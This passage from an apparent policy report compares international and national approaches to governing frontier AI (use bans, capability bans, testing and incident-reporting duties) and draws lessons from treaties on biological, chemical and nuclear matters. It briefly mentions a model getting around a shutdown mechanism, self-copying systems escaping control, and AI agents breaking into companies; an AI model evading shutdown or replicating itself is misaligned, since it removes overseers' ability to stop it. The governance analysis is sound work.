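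- Developers *acknowledge* the risk that people will strip the safeguards out of a model whose weights are public.

Incident reporting has more support in speeches than any other duty. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had asked for it in September, but governments in Paris agreed only that a mechanism might be worth exploring.

The shutdown commitment is the most substantial. One of the Global Call's examples of a red line was any system that people could not shut down immediately, and the declaration addresses the same danger by requiring a shutdown mechanism rather than prohibiting such systems. The commitment also covers models that a company uses only internally, which a rule about release would miss. A developer with no shutdown mechanism would break the commitment, but it is less clear whether a developer would break it if the model had found a way around an existing mechanism.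 The words "within their control" also exclude copies that other people have downloaded, and several signatories publish models that anyone can download.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those that national authorities have established or recognised, so the strength of the commitment depends on the country. EU law sets such standards, so there the declaration adds a political promise to a legal duty. In Canada, Japan and Britain, no binding law requires a model developer to test its models, so a developer has little to comply with. On this point, CeSIA was right that the declaration lacks force.

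Britain's change of position may matter more than any single clause, because Britain plans to seek global standards when it leads the G20 next year. It did not join the Call in September but signed in Paris seven weeks later. Three days later, it agreed with Norway to cooperate on international AI governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

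### Texts about sharing the benefits

Governments at the largest gatherings have said the least about what frontier developers must do. The United States and China both supported the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, but it deals mostly with access to AI and its economic benefits, and its safety measures are voluntary.

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote, so in principle every member supports it. Its mandate covers only non-military AI. According to Bruun and colleagues, its purposes include helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The rules provide for a summary by the co-chairs, so governments could attend in July 2026 without agreeing to anything.

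The Bridgetown summit, which had "AI safety" in its title, used its Call to Action to urge governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua. Participants also suggested regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but the summit left others to decide what it would contain.

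Many governments evidently see being left out of AI as a more pressing problem than dangerous models. This affects red lines and process duties equally, but only process duties obviously offer these governments something in return for agreeing. The Call for Control promises countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A government with no AI industry would gain expertise from a shared testing system, whereas a ban on a capability would give it only protection.

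### Twenty national rulebooks

National laws are a useful check on these commitments, because a government that has already written a rule at home has given some evidence that it means it. Schwab and colleagues searched for such rules in 19 countries and the EU. Their sample includes Britain, Japan, India, Kenya, Chile and the United Arab Emirates, but does not cover the United States or China. None of the 20 jurisdictions has a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's law.

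Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They accepted only original legal texts and applied the same eight-step test to each to decide whether it dealt with general-purpose AI. A text qualified if it defined such models or responded to a risk specific to them. A rule on loss of control or weapons uplift always counted, even if the rest of the text was general. The researchers then sorted each provision into one or more of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

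This produced 382 provisions in 101 instruments. Only about 84 of them (22 percent) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. The table divides the provisions by content. Some belong to more than one area, and the figures for risk assessment and incident reporting are estimates based on details in the paper.

| Content | Provisions | In binding law |
|---|---|---|
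| Prohibitions on a use | 90 | About half |
| Prohibitions on a capability | 24 | A fifth |
| Prohibitions on an outcome | 13 | No figure given |
| Duties and schemes for evaluation | 136 | 6, or 4 percent |
| Duties to assess systemic risk | About 65 | 10, or about 15 percent |
| Duties to report serious incidents | 27 | At least 5, or about 19 percent |

Red lines on the use of AI are by far the most likely to be legally binding. Evaluation has the most provisions of any category but the smallest known binding share. A larger share of capability prohibitions is binding, although the numbers are tiny, with about five binding capability bans and six binding evaluation provisions. This is surprising if one expects governments to find procedures easier to agree on than bans.

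The counts have limits. The researchers made one record for each section of a document, so a law divided into many short sections scores higher than one with a few long ones. They used AI models to help extract much of the material and to help translate texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. They based their categories partly on EU law, which helps explain why the EU covers them so well. One author, Caio Machado, works at The Future Society, which helps run the campaign for red lines. The main result is inconvenient for the campaign, so his affiliation is no reason to doubt it.

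### What the national rules forbid

The bans are mostly in areas where a country already had a suitable law. Legislators who want to stop sexual deepfakes of children or fake campaign videos can add a clause on AI to a criminal code or an election law, but they had no similar law to amend for models that copy themselves. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice.

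Coverage is therefore thinnest where the possible harm is greatest. Outside defence and national security law, Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on weapons uplift and none on offensive cyber capability. They found more prohibitions on loss of control, but nearly three-quarters of these come from the United Arab Emirates, mostly in non-binding ethics documents. They concluded that national practice largely could not supply the raw material for a treaty on red lines.

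Absolute prohibitions are the least likely to include a way of detecting breaches, and 27 of the 39 have none. Conditional bans more often include one because they usually belong to a regulatory system that already has inspectors. Of all 127 prohibitions, 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach. More than half of the rules that do address detection rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself. Only 14 percent of these rules name an outside monitor, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore.

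This weakens the claim that a prohibition is clearer than a procedure. A rule such as "AI systems must not deceive people" is easy to understand, but developers have little reason to change anything if nobody is responsible for checking for deception.

### What they want tested

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions on evaluation. Four of the six binding provisions require somebody to carry out an evaluation. Two of those four, an article of the EU's AI Act and an article of South Korea's AI law, apply to the company that built the model. (The paper's abstract mentions such a requirement only for the EU.) The other two cover conformity checks by the European Commission itself and audits of AI in Brazilian courts.

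Self-assessment is the usual method, appearing in 90 of the 136 provisions, while 30 allow for an independent third party. Even the EU's binding duty to run adversarial tests doesn't require an outsider to take part. Most provisions also name a kind of test without specifying a benchmark or a failing result. Safety testing is the most common kind, named in 21 provisions. Uplift trials appear only in the EU's code of practice and the British AI Security Institute's account of its methods. Tests of whether a system can be stopped or overridden appear four times, three of them in one assessment framework from New South Wales.

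Governments have set up bodies to evaluate AI models faster than they have passed laws. Britain, Canada and Japan test models themselves, and companies take part by agreement. Singapore and India publish voluntary evaluation methods. Of 11 jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. If the British institute found that a model gave novices serious help with a pathogen, it could publish the result or warn ministers, but it could not delay the model's release. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create binding duties, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts said they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

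Non-binding rules can still influence what companies do. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A bank that ignores a non-binding note from its supervisor can expect a question about it at their next meeting. Some of the 96 percent of evaluation provisions that lack legal force may therefore have more effect than their legal status suggests, at least on companies that depend on the regulator. A domestic bank is more likely to be in that position than a model developer in California.

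Incident reporting shows the same gap. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions sampled have no reporting duty of their own, although France and Germany are covered by the EU's. Only EU law places a binding duty on model developers to report serious AI incidents. No jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty to report near misses, the kind of event that Singapore's prime minister wants countries to share. India's plans for an incident database separate reporting from punishment so that companies have less reason to hide failures. An international minimum standard might do the same for near misses while keeping penalties for concealing serious harm.

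### Which content does best on each measure

Among texts with definite requests, those that set use red lines have the support of the most states, with 193 behind UNESCO's and 118 behind the nuclear resolution. Process duties can match that support when the wording is soft. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution that encourages testing and risk assessment before deployment. Only the 20 countries of the Call for Control have backed a text that refers to mandatory testing and access for outside evaluators. No state has signed on to capability red lines, unless one counts the 27 governments that promised thresholds in Seoul.

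The United States and China have both accepted a specific red line on the use of AI in nuclear weapons. Both have also accepted process duties, but only in general terms, in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the resolution of 2024. Neither signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. Of the two, only the United States joined the Seoul statement on capabilities. The two countries have therefore agreed slightly more on use red lines than on process duties or capability red lines, but only because of a single sentence on nuclear weapons, and neither side can check whether the other complies with it.

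Among legally binding rules, red lines on use clearly predominate in national law, but the only treaty among the international texts, the Council of Europe's convention, favours procedure. It requires states to have a system for assessing and managing the risks of AI. Its provision on prohibitions is also procedural, since it requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses. The convention concerns AI in general, and Schwab and colleagues found neither weapons uplift nor loss of control in its text. For frontier developers, the most important rules are the EU's, which are mainly process duties backed by fines.

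Process duties are the most specific, again because of the EU. Its AI Act sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, names the authority that receives the report, and sets a penalty. For frontier models, it requires reports "without undue delay". Some use red lines are also specific, such as the EU's ban on scraping facial images to build recognition databases, but states have argued for a decade about how to define an autonomous weapon. Capability red lines are the least specific, since none of the 24 national ones defines a threshold and neither does any international text.

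Governments have agreed most broadly on red lines for how AI is used and most specifically on process duties. Capability red lines come last on nearly every measure. The agreement on use is less helpful for a minimum standard for frontier AI than it looks, because it mostly binds armies, police forces, campaigners and people who make deepfakes. For example, a government can promise never to let AI launch a nuclear weapon without accepting any limit on which models a company may train.

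### Why the scores are hard to compare

The totals differ partly because of who could take part. Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, so totals above 100 are normal there. The Paris Declaration came out of a meeting of invited leaders and executives, so its nine signatures might mean that other governments disliked the text or that nobody asked them to sign.

A draft's sponsor can also matter more than its wording. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Russia wrote the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. One of its 13 points is that human rights deserve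 protection throughout the life of an AI system. European governments can hardly have objected to that, and were more likely voting on Russia's leadership and on how large a role the UN should have. The vote is therefore a misleading measure of support for the draft's contents.

Timing also distorts the record. The United States changed its vote on autonomous weapons from yes to no in 12 months, mostly because of events in Washington. The American government supported international work on AI safety when the Seoul statement was issued, but by the time of the Paris Declaration it rejected global governance, as it still does. The Call for Control followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies. If ministers had met in Seoul after those break-ins, they might have accepted more than they did.

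Differences in legal force probably distort a count of agreeing governments the most. Governments sign non-binding texts readily because breaking one has few consequences, and hundreds of such signatures may matter less than one law. UNESCO's 193 members and the few jurisdictions that can fine frontier developers, such as the EU and California, made different kinds of decisions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

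Three UN General Assembly votes on military AI resolutions in December 2025 are useful to compare because they shared a forum, a month and a lack of legal force. A resolution arranging informal discussions of military AI passed by 167 votes to 5. The one on autonomous weapons, which looks ahead to negotiations, received 164 votes to 6. The one on nuclear command, which calls on a few named powers to accept a definite limit, received 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Support fell as the request became more definite. The sponsors and subjects differed, and many of the abstainers may have been protecting a nuclear-armed ally, so three votes can't prove much. But they suggest that states respond to how demanding a text is at least as much as to whether it is a ban or a procedure.

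Nobody has put a capability red line to a comparable vote. The absence of signatories could mean that governments would refuse one, or only that no government has yet proposed one that includes a threshold. A General Assembly resolution against releasing models that give novices substantial help with biological weapons would not be binding and would still need a definition of "substantial", but it would show how many states are willing to support the principle, and whether they include the United States and China.

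## What older treaties show about prohibitions and procedures

Older treaties are better evidence than a General Assembly vote of what governments would do once one of their own companies had built a model with a dangerous capability. Governments have had decades to keep those treaties, cheat on them or leave, whereas a vote would show only how many are willing to condemn the capability. The five agreements below differ in what they require and how compliance is checked.

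| Agreement | Promise | Support | Who stayed out | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Never to develop, make or keep biological weapons | 189 parties | Israel, Egypt, Syria and a few others | Annual reports, complaints to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | The same for chemical weapons | 193 parties | Israel, Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan | Declarations and inspections |
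| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | To regulate civil nuclear power stations and report on their safety | More than 90 parties | Mostly countries without nuclear power | Review by other members |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Never to use, make or keep antipersonnel mines | About 160 parties | The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and others | Annual reports, fact-finding missions |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) | To ban human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity | 84 votes for, 34 against, 37 abstentions | Britain, China, France, India and Japan were among those against | None |

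The two weapons conventions have by far the most members, but a large membership doesn't always mean that a treaty covers the countries that matter most to its purpose. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations, and nearly all of them have joined the nuclear safety convention. The Mine Ban Treaty has many more members, but the countries with the largest stocks of mines have not joined.

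### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in 1975 and had 189 parties by December 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). All five permanent members of the UN Security Council are parties. The treaty has no international organisation to implement it. It has a support office, and in 2022 the parties agreed to increase its staff from three to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

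Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report every year on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. A record 113 did so for 2024, or about 60 percent of members. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation, and the Council has never carried one out, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, but the Council did not adopt its draft resolution, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

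The Soviet Union, one of the three countries that keep the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, was its worst known violator. It ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected the truth, but the treaty gave inspectors no right to visit. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

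Members tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Members resumed talks on inspections only after a conference in 2022, and the last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026 (CBW Events, 2026). Delegates had agreed on most of the text by August, but the part on verification is mostly about what future discussions of verification might cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

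The ban on biological weapons has probably still done some good. No government openly claims a right to them, so a government that wants them has to hide the work, which makes it slower and more expensive. An AI capability red line without inspections could similarly discourage public boasting and open releases, but it would do little about a model that a developer kept for its own use.

### What inspectors found, and what they missed

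The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a prohibition with process duties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 members according to OPCW's *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*, runs the checks. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) explains how they work:

1. Each member declares its chemical weapons, its weapons factories and the commercial plants that handle certain chemicals.
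2. Inspectors visit these sites regularly to see whether the declarations are accurate.
3. A member with a serious suspicion can demand an inspection of any other member at short notice. The suspect cannot refuse, and the visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it.
4. If someone may have used a chemical weapon, the OPCW can investigate.

By August 2025, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,304 tons of their declared chemical weapons. Inspectors had visited weapons sites 3,518 times and industrial sites 4,891 times. That is an impressive record, especially since the industrial sites include private companies with trade secrets. But the United States finished destroying its stock only in July 2023, 26 years after the treaty came into force.

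Syria exposed the limits of the system. It joined in 2013 and declared 26 locations, and inspectors verified the destruction of more than 1,300 tons of chemicals. But they could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and the OPCW later found that the Syrian armed forces had carried out several chemical attacks. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such suspension of any member, according to Newsday (2026).

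The OPCW set up a team to identify perpetrators in 2018, but the team could not enter Syria until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) confirmed that the old government had deliberately hidden much of its programme, and the organisation now suspects about 100 more sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared.

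The inspectors dealt well with what Syria declared but badly with what it hid, though they were right to doubt the declaration. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable system for showing that a Soviet report was false. But being caught did not stop Assad from using chemical weapons, and losing Syria's vote was a very mild penalty for these attacks.

No member has ever demanded a short-notice inspection of another. Governments probably fear retaliation, embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and having to reveal how they got their intelligence. A similar right in an AI treaty might also go unused, so the treaty would have to rely mainly on routine visits.

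The OPCW also can't verify that members use riot control agents, such as tear gas, only for policing. Members may keep these agents for police work but may not use them in war, and they don't have to accept regular inspections of their stocks. In 2024 and 2025, laboratories found one such agent in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line. An AI treaty that exempted military or internal models would create a similar but much larger gap in verification.

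### Peer review before and after Fukushima

Among older treaties, the Convention on Nuclear Safety comes closest to a minimum standard made up of process duties. Its members must have a regulator, license their nuclear power stations, assess safety and plan for emergencies. Every three years, each government reports on its compliance. Other governments send written questions about the report and discuss the answers at a closed meeting. The convention does not provide for inspectors or penalties.

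Japan took part in these reviews before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The convention requires governments to keep nuclear regulation effectively separate from the promotion of nuclear power, but Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted it. This was public knowledge, yet peer review did not change it. Japan created an independent regulator in 2012, after three reactors had melted down.

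Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have required upgrades to existing power stations, to limit contamination after an accident. The United States was among the countries that opposed it, and in 2015 members settled for a non-binding declaration. Even after a catastrophe, the requirements did not change, because tightening them would have cost members money. Critics of process duties fear this kind of outcome. The reviews may well have prompted smaller improvements, but nobody can say how many accidents they prevented.

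Governments can also neglect the paperwork itself, although a late report is at least easy to spot. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries had until February 2025 to submit new plans for cutting emissions. By September, only 57 of the 194 parties had done so (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

### A ban without the great powers

Canada and a group of mostly smaller countries negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty outside the usual UN forum, where the consensus rule would have given the big military powers a veto. They got an unqualified ban, but the big military powers did not join. Members have destroyed more than 50 million mines. The treaty also seems to have influenced some countries outside it. Exports nearly stopped, and the United States has used hardly any antipersonnel mines since 1991.

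This is the most encouraging precedent for states that want to adopt an AI red line without the United States or China. It became much less encouraging after Russia, which had never joined, laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Their governments decided that it was too dangerous to give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour was using, even though their view of what mines do to civilians had not changed.

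A capability red line would face the same pressure. A country might ban models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, but reconsider if a rival outside the treaty uses one against the country's power grid.

### How a popular ban on cloning failed

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings to produce babies. Hardly any government wanted to defend the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research too, and countries such as Britain, which allowed that research, would not agree. In 2003 a UN committee voted by a margin of one to postpone the talks.

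The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in 2005 adopted a declaration that calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Supporters of a ban on research cloning could read this as including one, while opponents could deny that the research was incompatible with human dignity. Britain continued research cloning. No scientist is known to have produced a cloned baby since, but the declaration contributed little to this, because many countries had banned reproductive cloning in their own laws and the procedure would be very dangerous.

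Almost everyone supported the narrow ban, but it failed because a large group would accept only a wider one. Negotiators could repeat the mistake with AI. Most governments would probably support a ban on releasing models that help terrorists make new pathogens. They are much less likely to support it as part of a package that also stops their companies from training larger models.

### Breadth and depth

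In the early 1990s several scholars of international law pointed out that states keep most of their treaties most of the time, usually without any threat of punishment. They concluded that penalties matter less than people think, and that most breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of money and skill. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep treaties so well because they mostly sign shallow ones, which ask for little more than the states would have done anyway.

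When a treaty demands more of a state, the state gains more by breaking it, so the other members need a stronger threat to deter violations. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that a treaty demands little.

The economist Scott Barrett has studied the trade-off between depth and membership, mainly in environmental treaties. No one can force a sovereign state to join a treaty, so joining has to be in its interest. Negotiators may have to choose between an agreement that requires a lot of a few countries and one that requires a little of many. Barrett showed that the second can do more good.

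In a hypothetical example, ten states are considering an AI treaty. The burden of complying with the full text is 1 unit for the first state, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10 for the state with the largest AI industry. Each state gains 4 units by joining, perhaps from access to markets and shared expertise, and joins if that gain is at least as large as its burden.

Only the first four states join the full text. If negotiators cut its depth to 40 percent, the costs fall to between 0.4 and 4, and all ten join. We compare the results by weighting each member by its cost at full depth, a rough stand-in for how much AI development it has, and multiplying by the depth of the text. The table adds a compromise at 57 percent (four-sevenths), the greatest depth at which the seventh state still joins.

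| Depth of the text | States that join | Sum of their weights | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 4 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 10 |
| 57 percent | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| 40 percent | 10 | 55 | 22 |

The shallow treaty does more than twice as much as the full treaty because it includes the states where most AI development happens. The four states that accept the full treaty together account for less than a fifth of that development.

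This result assumes that a treaty with half the depth prevents half the harm. Suppose instead that a treaty prevents harm only if its depth is above 50 percent, perhaps because weaker security rules don't stop anyone from stealing a model. The shallow treaty then achieves nothing, although every state has signed it. The compromise scores highest, at 16, but it leaves out the three states with the most AI. If the harm is a self-copying system that could escape from any country and spread to all of them, even 16 is too high, because one of those three states could cause the disaster alone.

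The example also assumes that each state gains 4 from joining, however weak the treaty is. If the gain came only from the safety measures, it would shrink with them. At 40 percent depth, each state would gain 1.6, the same four states would join, and the effect would fall to 4. So weakening a treaty attracts new members only if they gain something from it besides the safety measures.

Barrett therefore stresses ways of changing the payoff. In the example, all ten states would accept the 57 percent text if the gain rose from 4 to about 5.7. Penalties for staying out could have the same effect. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with countries outside it, which gives those countries a commercial reason to join. For AI, members could restrict chip sales to countries that stay out, or bar those countries' models from their own markets.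 These measures might persuade a middle-sized country to join, but they would be much harder to use against the United States or China, which supply many of the goods that members would threaten to withhold.

A treaty can also make each state's promise depend on the promises of others. A government might be willing to give up its best model only if its rival gave up an equivalent one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Some still haven't, so it is not in force 30 years later. Making an AI treaty wait for the United States and China would protect its other members from accepting limits that don't bind those two countries, but it would also let either country keep the treaty from taking effect.

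### Who pays for a prohibition

A state gives up almost nothing by accepting a ban on something it doesn't want. Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and thought biological ones would add little. The convention therefore required little further change from the United States. It required much more of the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons and violated the treaty.

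How much a state gives up by accepting a prohibition can also change after it signs. Landmines seemed easy to give up when Finland joined the ban in 2012, but not after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A government that signs a capability red line today may likewise not know how much it is giving up. Most countries have no company close to building a model that could design a new pathogen, so they could accept a ban on such models without giving anything up. The few countries whose companies are close would give up a lot, and their participation matters most.

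A long list of signatures under a capability red line would therefore be weak evidence of its effect. The same reasoning applies to process duties, but the difference in burden is smaller because a developer can still sell its model. This helps explain why nearly every country with nuclear power joined the safety convention, and why the convention could do so little about Japan's regulator.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required some of its members to do much that they would not otherwise have done, and it is the best evidence that states will sometimes accept demanding limits with intrusive checks. But by 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks, which were ageing, dangerous to store and of doubtful military use. The two largest owners had therefore nearly made the decision themselves, and the treaty extended it to all members. Nothing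 similar has happened with advanced AI, and both leading countries want more of it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI models are far more general than weapons. The chemical convention deals with a milder form of this problem by sorting chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 chemicals could help make a weapon but are also produced in large quantities for ordinary industrial purposes. Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The treaty allows factories to produce it for that purpose but bans its use in weapons.

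A frontier model doesn't fit into any one schedule like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the same weights may help one person design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Applying the convention's purpose test to AI would mean a red line on uses, supported by inspections, which would leave a dangerous model on sale. Judging by purpose also fails for autonomous replication, because a developer's good intentions don't make a system safe if it can copy itself without being asked.

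Commercial value makes a prohibition harder to agree on. Hardly anyone outside the arms industry lost money when governments banned nerve gas. The more promising comparison is with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which companies sold for use in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised little more than research and cooperation. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production, and they later tightened the cuts into a near-total phase-out. All 198 parties to the convention have also joined the protocol.

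The ozone treaties are the best precedent for the view that states should start with procedures and add prohibitions as they learn more. But they worked under favourable conditions. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Nobody has a substitute for a general-purpose AI model that keeps its useful abilities and removes the dangerous ones. States also had more time to act on ozone, because the layer thinned over decades, while a new generation of AI models arrives every few months.

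Finally, inspectors can't weigh an AI capability as they can chemical weapons. A person can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives, and counting the copies doesn't show what the model can do. Computer chips are the nearest thing to a countable stockpile, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its limits on them. To find existing chips, it would combine supply records, compulsory reports, intelligence, whistleblowers and data on electricity use. It also includes inspections on demand, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used.

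Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to tell whether their owners were training new models or only running existing ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might replace some inspections. These methods could verify a limit on training compute, but not a capability red line.

Frontier AI may be easier to inspect than the chemical industry in one respect. Chemical inspectors have visited plants in more than 80 countries, whereas there are at most a few dozen frontier developers, most of them in two countries. A small team could visit them all several times a year, but the two governments might limit what it could see.

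### How an agreement would end

A weapons treaty can be permanent because nobody expects nerve gas, for example, to become safe, but most plans to limit frontier AI are meant to be temporary. In July 2026 Lennart Finke presented a workshop paper on how such an agreement should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have accepted a cap on training compute and that some weaker AI powers have not.

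Finke looked at comparable treaties on nuclear arms, warships, missile defence, biological weapons and the environment. None of them sets conditions under which the whole treaty lapses because its purpose has been achieved. Their exit clauses mainly cover a member that wants to leave early, and often allow it to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its highest interests.

States have used withdrawal clauses in awkward ways. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed that decision, and left in 2003, though many members don't recognise the departure. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but this is weak evidence of compliance, because a government that wants the weapons has little reason to leave a treaty without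 inspections. The Soviet Union, for example, remained a member while violating the convention. Finland, by contrast, left the mine ban openly. An AI treaty with effective verification might therefore lose more members.

An AI agreement would need a rule for when to raise its cap. Finke suggests judging possible rules mainly by whether they track the real danger. It also matters whether states keep enough sovereignty, whether everyone can tell that the condition for raising the cap has been met, and whether similar rules have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is clear, but it would arrive whether or not raising the cap was safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Waiting until safety research has advanced far enough addresses the danger directly, but governments would argue about what counts as enough.

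People would also try to manipulate the rule. A company that wanted the cap raised would try to meet the rule's wording whether or not its systems were safe. If the rule required a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This borrows from the ozone treaties, where governments first agreed to find out what was needed. Unlike in those treaties, the limits would apply from the start.

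The agreement's weakness is that its limits expire if talks fail. Extending it takes consent, so a government that wants the limits to end can refuse both the conditions and the extension, and then wait. A rule that kept the limits in place until members agreed to change them would instead favor governments that want to keep them, but fewer governments would sign up to it.

Any member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, a member could withdraw in time to keep up. That reassures governments that fear falling behind, but the limits could also collapse within four months of a rival's first serious challenge. If every country able to build frontier AI had joined, Finke would omit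 the withdrawal clause.

A capability red line bans a dangerous ability and could in principle stay the same, while a compute cap needs regular adjustment. Finke accepts this but thinks a compute cap with conditions for relaxing it is more promising for now, partly because dangerous capabilities are so hard to define.

Process duties need much less of this machinery. A government whose rival pulls ahead has a reason to abandon limits, but it gains little by abandoning tests and incident reports. Negotiators could therefore put the limits in a separate protocol, as they did for the ozone layer. A state that left the protocol would still have to test its models and report incidents to the others.
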